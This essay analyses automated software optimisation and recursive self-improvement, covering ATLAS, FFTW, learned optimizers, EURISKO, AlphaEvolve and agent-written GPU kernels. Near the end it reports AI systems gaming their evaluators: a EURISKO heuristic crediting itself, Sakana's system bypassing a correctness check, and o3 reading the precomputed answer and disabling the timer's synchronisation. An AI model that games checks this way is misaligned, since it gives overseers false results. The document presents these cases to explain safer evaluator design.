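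An autotuner could have supplied only the gains that came from trial and error. The program ran 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast with a tile size of 32 as with 16, 64 or 128. With a tile size of 4, it took more than twice as long as it did without tiling.

Starting from Python loops also inflates the total speedup, since anyone who needed a fast answer would not use them. The final version is 140 times as fast as C code in the best loop order at `-O2`, or about 8 times as fast per core.

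Matrix multiplication is one of the few programs whose maximum possible speedup is easy to calculate. These loops need about 137 billion operations, and the server can do at most 836 billion a second, so no program that uses this method can finish in less than 0.16 seconds. The 0.39-second version can therefore be sped up by at most another factor of 2.4. Intel's professionally tuned library took 0.41 seconds.

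Leiserson told his students not to expect gains of this size from other programs. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the top* that software, algorithms and hardware design are now the most promising sources of speed, because transistors cannot get much smaller. But they expect these gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns.

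### How ATLAS chooses its parameters

ATLAS (Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software) produces a fast version of the BLAS, a standard set of matrix and vector routines that scientific programs call. Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000) explain in *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* that they automated this work because hand-tuning takes experts many months per machine, and the machine is usually well on its way to being obsolete by the time they finish. ATLAS typically tunes the routines in one to two hours per number format when a user installs it.

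It starts by probing the processor. To find the size of the fastest cache, it reads a fixed amount of data from smaller and smaller areas of memory and looks for the largest jump in speed. It also estimates how many registers it can use and checks whether the processor can multiply and add in a single instruction.

These measurements narrow the search, which could otherwise include hundreds of thousands of versions. Yotov, Li and colleagues, in *Is Search Really Necessary to Generate High-Performance BLAS?*, worked out the next steps from ATLAS's source code. ATLAS settles the main parameters one at a time:

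1. The tile size. It tries multiples of 4 from 16 up to 80, or up to the square root of the number of values the cache holds if that is smaller.
2. The register block, a small piece of C with *m* rows and *n* columns that stays in registers while the program updates it. This needs *mn* registers for C, *m* + *n* for entries of A and B, and a few more, *s*, for products waiting to be added.
3. The amount of unrolling in the innermost loop.
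4. The gap between each multiplication and the addition that uses its result.
5. The pattern in which the code loads numbers from memory.

With 32 registers and *s* = 4, a 4-by-4 register block fits because it needs 16 + 8 + 4 = 28 registers, but a 5-by-5 block would need 25 + 10 + 4 = 39.

With, say, 17 tile sizes, 10 register blocks, 20 amounts of unrolling and 6 gaps, trying every combination would take 20,400 runs, while settling one parameter at a time takes 53. But settling them one at a time can miss the best combination, because the best tile size may depend on an amount of unrolling that ATLAS hasn't chosen yet.

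ATLAS speeds up a routine more when the routine reuses its data more often. Whaley and colleagues report gains of roughly 0% to 15% for routines that combine two vectors, 10% to 300% for a matrix and a vector, and orders of magnitude for two matrices. Multiplying two large matrices uses each number thousands of times, so keeping it in cache saves thousands of fetches from main memory. Adding two vectors uses each number only once, so reordering the work can't avoid fetching it.

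### How FFTW assembles a transform

FFTW searches over algorithms as well as parameters. It computes the discrete Fourier transform, which turns a series of *n* measurements into the strengths of the frequencies that make it up. The obvious method takes about *n*² operations, while a fast Fourier transform (FFT) takes about *n* log *n*.

Most FFT programs use some form of the Cooley–Tukey algorithm, according to *Implementing FFTs in Practice* (Johnson and Frigo, 2008). For a transform of size *n* = *a* × *b*, the algorithm does *b* transforms of size *a*, multiplies the results by certain constants, and then does *a* transforms of size *b*. Each smaller transform can be split again.

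A transform of size 1,024 could first be split as 2 × 512, 4 × 256, 32 × 32 and so on. If any power of two can be a factor, there are 512 ways to write 1,024 as an ordered list of factors, not counting the different orders in which the program could work on the pieces. FFTW's planner finds the fastest plan for each smaller size once and reuses it inside every larger one, so in this example it would compare 55 alternatives instead of 512.

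Frigo and Johnson, in *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3*, point out that this method, called dynamic programming, may miss the fastest plan. The speed of a piece depends on what runs around it, so the piece that is fastest on its own may not be fastest inside a larger transform.

For the smallest pieces, the planner picks from about 150 fragments of C code, which a special-purpose compiler generates from mathematical descriptions of the algorithms. Frigo and Johnson compared FFTW with more than 50 other FFT programs and found it generally faster than the other publicly available ones and about as fast as the libraries that processor makers had tuned for their own chips. The user can create a plan once and run it any number of times. Someone who needs only a few transforms can have the planner quickly produce a reasonable plan.

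Frigo and Johnson remark that the way FFTW describes a problem limits the plans it can explore. The 1997 version introduced the planner and the generated fragments, the 1998 version had a new generator, and they rewrote the system for the 2003 version so that it could consider many more plans. They raised the limit themselves each time, since the planner can only choose among the plans they have made possible.

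### Trying out compiler settings

Most programs don't come with a generator of alternative versions, but an ordinary compiler can produce them when its settings are changed. Iterative compilation means compiling a program many times with different settings, timing each result and keeping the fastest. Whaley and colleagues predicted in 2000 that compilers would eventually do something like this themselves at very high optimization levels, for programs that people run often enough to make up for the extra compile time.

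Sixty on/off settings have 2^60, or about 10^18, possible combinations. Trying one a second would take 37 billion years, so a tuner has to sample. If it tries *n* combinations at random, the chance that at least one is among the best fraction *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 tries, the chance of reaching the best 5% is over 99%, and the chance for the best 1% is 63%. It takes 1,000 tries to have a 63% chance of reaching the best 0.1%.

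Whether those extra tries are worthwhile depends on how much faster the rare combinations are. In the neural-network test from *Collective Mind, Part II*, trying at least 100 combinations gave a larger speedup than eight years of new GCC releases. SuperCoder also gained a lot from writing eight versions of each program instead of one.

Leiserson's tile sizes show the usual shape of the curve. The six sizes he tried, from 4 to 128, gave times of 6.74, 2.76, 2.49, 1.74, 2.33 and 2.13 seconds. Someone who tried them in a random order and kept the best so far would, on average, have these results:

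| Sizes tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average best time (seconds) | 3.03 | 2.13 | 1.98 | 1.88 | 1.81 | 1.74 |

The second trial saves 0.9 seconds and the sixth saves less than 0.1.

Keeping the fastest of many timed versions also makes the gain look larger than it is. Suppose 100 versions are equally fast, but incidental factors such as memory layout make their measured times vary with a standard deviation of 1%. The fastest will then look about 2.5% better than the average.

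### Search against a model of the machine

Yotov and colleagues tested whether ATLAS needed to search. They kept its code generator and replaced the search with formulas that calculate each parameter from the processor's properties. Any difference in speed therefore came from the choice of parameters.

Their formula for the tile size starts from what has to stay in the cache. With ATLAS's loop order, that is one whole tile of A, one column of a tile of B and one entry of C, so the tile size *N* must satisfy

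*N*² + *N* + 1 ≤ the number of values the cache holds.

A 64-kilobyte cache holds 8,192 values of eight bytes each, so *N* can be as large as 90. Requiring all three tiles to fit would limit it to 52. More detailed versions of the formula, which account for how caches discard old data, lower the limit from 90 to 84.

The formulas took no measurable time, while ATLAS's search took from 8 minutes on a DEC Alpha to more than 8 hours on an Intel Itanium 2. The table compares the speed of the resulting code for multiplying one pair of tiles.

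| Processor | Model compared with search | After repairs to the model |
|---|---|---|
| DEC Alpha 21264 | 7% slower | no change |
| IBM Power 3 | 3% slower | no change |
| IBM Power 4 | 2% slower | no change |
| SGI R12K | 4% slower | no change |
| Sun UltraSPARC IIIi | 17% faster | no change |
| Intel Itanium 2 | 55% slower | about equal |
| AMD Opteron 240 | 38% slower | about equal |
| AMD Athlon MP | 20% slower | faster |
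| Intel Pentium III | 6% slower | slightly faster |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 40% slower | 3% slower |

The model did better on the UltraSPARC because ATLAS had measured the cache as 16 kilobytes instead of 64 and so never tried a large enough tile. The model did much worse on the Itanium because it chose a tile to fit the fastest cache, which on that processor cannot hold floating-point numbers. The search did better there but stopped at 80, the largest size ATLAS allows, and a tile of about 360 was faster still.

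On the Opteron, the search chose a 6-by-1 register block, which by ATLAS's rule shouldn't fit in the eight available registers. It also chose the setting for a combined multiply-and-add instruction, which the Opteron doesn't have. This worked because the setting stopped ATLAS from arranging the instructions itself. GCC then rearranged them so that one register could hold each product in turn. The processor used its spare internal registers to keep the products apart.

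Yotov and colleagues worked out why this was fast and added a rule to the model for similar processors. That rule accounts for the improvement on all four AMD and Pentium machines. The search had found the trick without anyone understanding it, but people no longer needed the search once they knew why the trick worked. Something similar happened with AlphaDev's sorting routines.

Whaley and colleagues had argued that the best tile size depends on too many interacting factors to work out in advance. The Alpha results partly support this. The search's tile size of 72 beat the model's 84 partly because speed peaked at multiples of 8, and Yotov and colleagues could not explain why. But the model's code was only 7% slower there, and about 4% slower on complete multiplications of large matrices. Yotov and colleagues said they did not know whether a model could choose among whole algorithms, as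 FFTW does, and they suggested that a model followed by a short search near its prediction might work best for large programs.

Handwritten code often beat both methods. The fastest code on the Alpha used routines by Kazushige Goto, a programmer known for tuning matrix multiplication by hand. On the UltraSPARC, handwritten code was about 50% faster than what ATLAS's search produced. On the Pentium 4, ATLAS's generated code did about 1.5 billion operations a second, and a handwritten routine did 3.3 billion. Most of that gap came from vector instructions, which ATLAS's generator could not produce, so a longer search would not have closed it.

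ATLAS's developers dealt with this by letting users add their own routines, as its guide for contributors explains. During installation, ATLAS times these routines against its generated code and uses whichever is faster, which is how the finished library reached 3.3 billion operations a second on the Pentium 4. Dongarra has acknowledged that Goto's programs could still outperform ATLAS, and advised people who wanted the fastest code to use Goto's.

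### Starting again on each new machine

Autotuning's main advantage is that it can keep up with new hardware. In *Code Synthesis for Automatic Tuning*, Yelick, Vuduc and Demmel argue for replacing hand tuning because it is too slow to keep up with changes in processors and compilers. When Sun's UltraSPARC was new, GCC could use only 16 of its 32 floating-point registers, and ATLAS tuned its code for 16. After GCC's developers fixed this, rerunning ATLAS produced faster code that used all 32. Whaley and colleagues point out that hand tuning would have meant writing two libraries.

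These gains don't compound from one machine to the next. Suppose tuning makes a routine 1.5 times as fast as the default version on each of five successive machines. On the fifth machine, the tuned routine is still 1.5 times as fast as the default, not 7.6 (1.5^5) times as fast. The rest of the improvement since the first machine came from the hardware. A new machine may even require undoing the tuning for the old one. For example, the best tile size was 88 on the Alpha and about 360 on the Itanium.

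The tuner doesn't improve either. ATLAS tries a fixed set of candidates, so a faster ATLAS would choose the same parameters sooner. Its round gain *k* is therefore zero, as it is when GCC compiles itself. The improvements to the methods in this section came from people, who contributed vector routines to ATLAS, repaired the model after studying the Opteron and widened the range of plans in FFTW. Tuning can help with that work by saving experts months on each new machine. Some tuners do adjust their own settings, and the best-studied are the learned optimizers in the next section.

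## Learned optimizers and optimizers that train or tune themselves

A learned optimizer trains neural networks, whereas a learned heuristic is a decision rule inside a compiler that engineers train from data to replace a handwritten one.

A compiler with a better heuristic produces better programs, but that doesn't help anyone find the next heuristic, as was the case with GCC's bootstrap. A learned optimizer is a neural network, so it can train its own successor, and a better optimizer may train a better successor.

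### Learned decisions inside LLVM

Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. This can make a program larger, or smaller if later passes can simplify the copies. LLVM estimates the cost of each copy and compares it with a threshold that engineers have adjusted for years. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021), from Google, replaced this rule with a small neural network to make programs as small as possible.

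The network only decides whether to inline. LLVM's existing code checks that inlining is legal and carries it out, so a bad decision can make the program larger but not incorrect. For each call, the network receives 11 numbers, such as how many places call the function and how many of its arguments are constants. Training had four steps:

1. The engineers collected more than 28,000 files of intermediate representation from a Google search application, saved just before inlining.
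2. They trained the network to imitate LLVM's own choices, so that it started from a reasonable rule.
3. They compiled samples of the files with the network, added some randomness to its choices, and recorded the decisions and the final size of each file.
4. When a file came out smaller than LLVM's rule made it, the training algorithm made the decisions in that file more likely. When it came out larger, the algorithm made them less likely. The engineers then repeated steps 3 and 4.

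Every decision in a file gets the same credit, because nobody knows how large a function will be until later passes have run. Training therefore needs more data, but about 12 hours on 100 parallel workers still produced a network that made the search application 4.95% smaller than LLVM's most aggressive size-reducing setting did. A deeper network, trained by a different method with about 60 times as many worker-hours, reached 5.94%. The same networks shrank programs they had not trained on by up to 7%, and they still beat LLVM's rule four months later, though by somewhat less. They added about 1% to compile time.

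Trofin and colleagues started with code size because they could measure it exactly, while running times are noisy. They planned to apply the method next to speed and to register allocation, which decides whether values stay in registers or go to memory. To avoid timing programs, they proposed rewarding the network for reducing the extra moves that allocation creates, weighted by how often each one runs. According to *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (2023), researchers had by then built two learned register allocators for LLVM, along with learned rules for ordering passes and splitting loops.

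Google still uses a neural network for inlining, but readable code can now reduce program size by about as much. In *Magellan* (2026), Chen, Novikov and colleagues had a language model write inlining rules in C++, tested each rule by compiling real programs, and had the model revise the best ones. Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the neural network reduced program size by an average of 8.52% and the best C++ rule by 8.79%. The new rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, and engineers can maintain it like any other code.

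Improving speed was much harder. Chen and colleagues searched for an inlining rule that made Clang itself run faster, starting from a rule that never inlines. One model stalled at 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule. A newer model, starting from the same point, still hadn't beaten LLVM's rule after about a week. It beat that rule, by 0.61%, only when it started from the older model's best attempt. That is a real achievement on a program already using profile-guided optimization, but it equals only four to seven months of ordinary compiler progress at 1% to 2% a year. For register allocation, the best rule they found was 0.15% worse than the human one.

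The search spent much of its time compiling and running Clang, so its own result could shorten the next search by at most about 0.6%.

### How people train an optimizer

A neural network contains adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program measures the network's error, called the loss, and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With *w* for a weight, *g* for its gradient and *a* for a step size called the learning rate, the simplest rule is

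*w* ← *w* − *a* × *g*.

Adam, for many years the usual choice for training neural networks, keeps running averages of each gradient and its square and uses them to scale the steps. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks the weights a little at every step. People designed both rules, and users still have to choose the learning rate.

A learned optimizer replaces *a* × *g* with the output of a small neural network:

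*w* ← *w* − *U*(*g*, other information; *θ*).

Here *θ* stands for the small network's own weights. The same small network handles every weight of the large one, so it can train models of any size. Finding a good *θ* is called meta-training, and it uses two nested loops:

1. Choose a task, such as training a small image classifier that starts with random weights.
2. In the inner loop, train the classifier for *N* steps with the current rule and record its final loss.
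3. Do the same with *θ* moved slightly in a random direction, and again with *θ* moved the opposite way.
4. In the outer loop, change *θ* in the direction that gave the lower loss, averaged over many tasks and random directions.
5. Repeat from step 1.

The estimated slope along the random direction *ε* is (*L*₊ − *L*₋) / (2*σ*), where *σ* is the size of the move and *L*₊ and *L*₋ are the two final losses. With *σ* = 0.01 and losses of 2.0 and 2.2, the slope is −10, so the outer loop moves *θ* in the direction of *ε*. This technique, called evolution strategies, also produced the deeper inlining network. It needs only the final losses, so an implementation can skip step 2, which mainly tracks progress.

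Meta-training is expensive because each outer step requires whole training runs.

### VeLO

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) reports by far the largest meta-training run until then, which used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) over about four weeks. Each outer step combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks, and the inner runs lasted up to 20,000 steps, later extended to 200,000. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the run's total computation at roughly ten times that used to train the language model GPT-3.

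VeLO has no settings to tune. On a test set of 83 small tasks, each taking less than an hour on one chip, it beat Adam on every task, even with Adam's learning rate tuned. Adam took more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss on about half the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. VeLO also beat a close relative of Adam, tuned with 1,000 attempts per task, on more than 85% of the tasks.

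These ratios are based on step counts, and each VeLO step takes more computation. VeLO also needs about twice as much memory as Adam. The 83 tasks resembled the ones used for meta-training, but VeLO also did well on some unfamiliar problems. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, 46,000 steps of VeLO beat 184,000 steps of a tuned baseline.

VeLO failed on large models and long runs. Metz and colleagues found that it fell behind once models had more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and lost to an untuned Adafactor, another hand-designed optimizer. On the crystal problem, runs of 200,000 steps or more did worse than both the baseline and VeLO's own shorter runs. Only a few of the meta-training tasks had used models with at least 25 million weights.

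VeLO also requires the total number of training steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out. It sets its step sizes according to when the run will end, and the loss often drops sharply just before then. Training past the planned end tends to give poor results.

These limits made it hard for VeLO to save as much computation as its meta-training had used. If VeLO halved the computation for each run, then to save that much, users would have to apply it to training that would otherwise take 8,000 TPU-months. Training large language models would reach that total fastest, but VeLO didn't work on them.

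### Learned against hand-designed optimizers since 2022

Meta-training now takes far less compute. VeLO used nearly 3 million TPU-hours, while *Celo* (2025) used 24 GPU-hours and Celo2 used 4.5. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times the size of its meta-training tasks, and beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW.

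Much of this improvement came from people deciding what the network should not learn. VeLO learned its own schedule of step sizes, while Celo2 leaves the overall step size to the user and rescales every update to a standard size. In a test on a small language model, this rescaling alone reduced the loss from 3.96 to 3.81. Celo2 also uses a technique from Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and others designed by hand in 2024. Muon starts from a running average of the gradients, as Adam does, but adjusts each matrix of updates so that a few strong directions don't dominate.

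On a 124-million-weight language model, the best version of Celo2 ended with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564, effectively a tie. The two differ only in the input to the step Celo2 borrows from Muon, which is a running average of the gradients in Muon and the learned network's output in Celo2. The learned network therefore did no better than a running average on this test.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improved the meta-training of Celo2 and tested the resulting optimizer on models with hundreds of millions of weights. The optimizer beat tuned AdamW on every task, but Muon still had the lowest loss on language models.

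Developers of leading models have mostly chosen hand-designed optimizers. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that the recent open models Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all trained with Muon, and cites evidence that Muon needs half as much computation as AdamW. Hand-designed optimizers also lead AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly optimizers reach a target on fixed hardware. In its first competition, which drew 18 entries, Distributed Shampoo won among optimizers with adjustable settings and Schedule-Free AdamW won among those without, according to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025). *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that an updated Schedule-Free AdamW again came first among 13 entries without adjustable settings, followed by what was in effect plain AdamW.

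Learned optimizers are now cheap and stable enough to compete, but the best ideas in them still come from people who study hand-designed optimizers.

### Optimizers that train their successors

*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the VeLO group, used Adam to meta-train a learned optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, then used that optimizer to meta-train new ones from scratch. The paper compares this to the first time a compiler can compile itself.

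Unlike a faster GCC, which produces exactly the same next compiler, a better optimizer may find a better *θ*, so the round gain *k* doesn't have to be zero. In this experiment, though, the first round gained almost nothing. The learned optimizer trained its successors about as well as Adam did for 10,000 outer steps, the longest run in its own training, and then diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling. The group ran only this one round.

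The next experiment, *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), used no hand-designed optimizer to train the learned ones. It started with ten learned optimizers that had random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, together with the optimizer that was training it. Half the time it also assigned a new trainer at random. The run lasted ten days, enough for about 80 rounds of comparison, and used 500,000 processor cores, or 120 million core-hours.

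At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged. After several days they matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster, because better optimizers were now doing the training, and beat Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task.

This is the clearest recorded case of gains that grew from round to round, so *k* was probably above 1 for part of the run. But the optimizers began with almost no ability, so they had a lot of room to improve. A network with random weights often improves slowly at first and then faster even with a fixed trainer, and the group reported no matching run with Adam as the trainer, so it is unclear how much of the acceleration came from feedback. The group measured the final result on the kinds of task the optimizers had trained on. The run ended after ten days without showing where the gains would level off. A year later, the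 group wrote that optimizers from these experiments were not reliable enough to do all the meta-training.

VeLO was a much stronger optimizer, and its meta-training tasks had even included training other learned optimizers. The group tested it as a trainer at several scales:

| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Three small optimizers, each for a single task | as good as Adam or better on two, diverged on the third |
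| A small optimizer for a mix of tasks | level with tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own design, on the same mix | diverged; more stable with four times as much data per step, but behind tuned Adam |
| The 2020 design, at full scale | kept improving |
| VeLO's own design, at full scale | diverged quickly |

Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were not yet achievable, because training an optimizer was too different from the tasks VeLO was trained on. The 2021 population may have avoided this problem because poor trainers were removed along the way and trainers were scored partly on the optimizers they produced.

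Even a stable VeLO would probably not have improved without limit. In the group's tests, the 2020 optimizer was roughly level with tuned Adam. Training VeLO took about 100 times as much computation, and VeLO was about 4 times as fast as Adam on a typical task. Suppose all of that gain came from the extra computation, and that VeLO was also 4 times as fast at training optimizers. Using it as the trainer would be like having 4 times as much computation. At the same rate of return, the next optimizer would be faster by a factor of 4^(log 4 / log 100), or about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, each round gives 0.3 times the gain of the one before, so *k* is about 0.3 and the total speedup over Adam levels off at about 7 times instead of 4.

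That is about 20 times the estimate for a superoptimizer that tries every sequence, but it is generous because people also gave VeLO a better design and more varied tasks than the 2020 optimizer had.

### Tuning the tuner

An algorithm configurator is an autotuner for the settings of any program. One of the most widely used, irace, starts by running random combinations of settings on sample problems. *A Framework for Generating Informative Benchmark Instances* (2022) describes how it uses statistical tests to drop the worst combinations early, which saves time for promising ones. It then draws new combinations close to the survivors and tests them the same way, repeating this until its budget runs out.

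irace has settings of its own, such as how much evidence it needs before dropping a combination, so it can in principle tune itself. The obstacle is cost. If a normal tuning job takes 5,000 test runs, trying 200 settings for irace on five jobs each would take 5 million. In 2017 Nguyen Dang and colleagues got around this by replacing the real programs with statistical models that predicted how each combination would perform. They used irace to tune irace on these models, and the new settings showed a clear improvement over the defaults.

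That was a single round. A second round could use the better settings to search for still better ones, but it would search the same short list of options, so it could gain only what the first had missed. The same is true when a programmer reruns a search over compiler flags. Tuning doesn't change irace's method, which people have improved by hand. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) lists several of their changes, including restarts that keep the surviving combinations from becoming too similar and a rule that stops slow runs early. A recent extension, *irace-evo* (2025), adds a language model that rewrites code as well as choosing settings.

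### EURISKO

The earliest of these attempts was also the most ambitious, because the program could rewrite the rules it used to find new rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began with AM, a 1976 program that explored elementary mathematics. AM stored concepts as short pieces of Lisp code and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to create new concepts. One heuristic was to give both inputs of an operation the same value, which turns multiplication into squaring.

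AM made interesting discoveries for a while and then slowed down. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute the slowdown to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. Lenat responded by building EURISKO, which treated heuristics as another subject to explore. It stored them in the same form as its other concepts, so a heuristic could modify other heuristics or itself.

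At first this produced almost nothing useful. Lenat and Brown explain that a small change to a short Lisp function often gives another meaningful mathematical function, but heuristics were long pieces of Lisp, and small changes usually broke them. They designed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labeled parts, so changing one part usually gave a sensible variant. The loop began to work only after people changed the representation, much as FFTW could search a wider range of plans only after its developers rewrote it.

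Lenat (1983) gives dozens of examples of discoveries that EURISKO made in many fields. Its best-known success was in a war game in which players design fleets of ships. EURISKO's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982 under changed rules. But Lenat regularly reviewed its results and discarded bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory.

Lenat's EURISKO could use new heuristics to help write later ones, so it went through many rounds. But Lenat's evidence consists of individual discoveries. It doesn't show whether each generation of heuristics was better than the last at producing the next, so *k* can't be calculated from it.

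EURISKO's scoring system also caused trouble. The program rated its heuristics by the value of what they helped to discover, and one heuristic that it had written rose almost to the top by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Lenat had to put part of the program's code out of reach of its heuristics. GCC's bootstrap doesn't have this problem because a comparison of two files decides whether it worked, so no part of the compiler can earn a higher score by interfering.

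Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that AM's early promise had not produced a generation of automated mathematicians. Lenat had concluded that programs like his lacked the everyday knowledge needed to tell good ideas from bad ones, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand. Language models now get much of this knowledge from text. The next section covers what happens when they rewrite the software they run on.

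## AI systems that speed up the software they run on

EURISKO depended on Lenat to throw out its bad ideas. In newer systems, a language model proposes a change to a program, an automatic test scores it, and the system keeps the changes that score well. The model can replace a program's method as well as its code, whereas an autotuner chooses only among versions that a person has made possible. If the program helps to train or run language models, the gain also makes the next model cheaper. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that companies can use a better AI system in research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

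A language model can speed up a kernel, a small routine that performs much of the computation on an AI chip. It can also save researchers time and make new models improve faster. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others. A much faster kernel may shorten training by only 1%, and researchers who write code twice as fast may not find good ideas any sooner.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

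Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves a program by imitating natural selection, in a loop that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lays out:

1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from its database and a prompt from a pool.
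3. A language model uses them to write a modified program.
4. AlphaEvolve compiles the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. If the program is correct and ranks near the top, AlphaEvolve adds it to the database and returns to step 2.

STOKE avoids getting stuck by accepting some changes that make the program worse. AlphaEvolve can instead evolve several populations separately, or keep the best program at each level of length or complexity.

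AlphaEvolve's best-known use inside Google was on tiling, the technique that ATLAS tunes. Training Gemini, Google's language model, involves multiplying large matrices on TPUs, and the kernel that does this has to divide each multiplication into pieces that suit the chip's memory. An autotuner would have to start again whenever the shapes of the matrices changed, and a general rule took engineers months to write. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to evolve such a rule, a function that takes the shapes and returns a way of dividing the work. Any candidate would give correct results, but a bad one could make the kernel slow, so they timed each on real TPUs.

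The best rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Amdahl's law gives the share of training that the kernel must have taken. If that share was *p*, a speedup of 1.23 saves

*p* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187*p*.

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives *p* ≈ 0.053, or about 5%. The 1% is rounded, and a true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put *p* between about 3% and 8%. Even if the kernel had taken no time at all, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

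The 1% gain is useful, equal to six to twelve months of compiler progress at the usual rate, but very little of it feeds back into further gains. Suppose Google used the freed 1% of its computation for more searching and got the returns that Wei and colleagues measured for SuperCoder, about 10% for each doubling of attempts. The kernel would become another 0.14% faster and training about 0.006% faster, so the round gain *k* is about 0.006. This estimate ignores the chance that a better Gemini would propose better rules, but a 1% saving in training is too small to make Gemini noticeably better.

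Companies find other uses for freed computation. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the models' GPU time fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026), other models used about 85% of the freed time.

The saving in engineers' time may have mattered more than the 1%. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of work.

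### What AlphaEvolve has done since

The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-center scheduling, circuit design and compiler-optimized code among AlphaEvolve's other early targets. The scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers, which would otherwise have stood idle. By editing the compiler's output, AlphaEvolve made a GPU kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, 32% faster. Engineers tested that code on random inputs during the search, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct.

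Later work used AlphaEvolve for other tasks, including the search in Magellan, whose inlining rule made Clang 0.61% faster. The encryption paper applies it to code that computes on encrypted data using TPUs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems, matching the best known answer on most and improving on several, but these results don't make Gemini cheaper to train.

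Other groups can now run similar searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that works with openly available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules led the system to valid solutions. They understood much of what they wanted only after seeing what the system did with an incomplete description. Tiling a kernel is an unusually easy case because the goal is to reduce running time and any tiling is valid.

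### Kernels written by agents, and rigged timers

Agents have also written whole kernels. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 250 tasks in which a model must write a GPU kernel that does the same job as a given piece of neural-network code, but faster. The code is written in PyTorch, a standard toolkit. The best models at the time matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. A few weeks later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, dropped 45 flawed tasks, let models make repeated attempts with feedback, and got an average speedup of 1.8x. By early 2026 *CUDA Agent*, which was trained with measured running time as its reward, beat PyTorch's own compiler on every task in the two easier groups and on 92% of those in the hardest group.

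PyTorch's kernels have to work for any user, so a kernel written for one fixed shape has a built-in advantage. An AI company would already have tuned its most important kernels.

Some of the most impressive reported speedups were false. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its *AI CUDA Engineer* had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outside programmers tested one that was supposedly 150 times as fast and found it was about 3 times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

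METR described a more elaborate case in June 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a fast GPU kernel. The model searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. Without that step, the clock would stop too early, because the main processor hands the GPU a job and carries on.

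EURISKO had the same kind of failure when one of its heuristics took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. An evaluator is safer when the candidate can't access it, and a person can also check the result against the hardware's limits. Leiserson's server needed at least 0.16 seconds for its matrix multiplication, so a reported time of 0.05 seconds with the same method would have to be an error or a cheat.

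### Speeding up training code

Anthropic includes speedup tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In one test, the model must speed up an unoptimized program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged a 34-fold speedup in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April. In a separate kernel test, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup in its best attempt, more than Anthropic expected an expert to achieve in 40 hours.

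These numbers are large in large part because the starting code was unoptimized, as the Python loops were in Leiserson's matrix multiplication. The tests measure what a model can do in place of a skilled programmer, but not how much faster Anthropic's own training could run, because its engineers have already made the obvious improvements.

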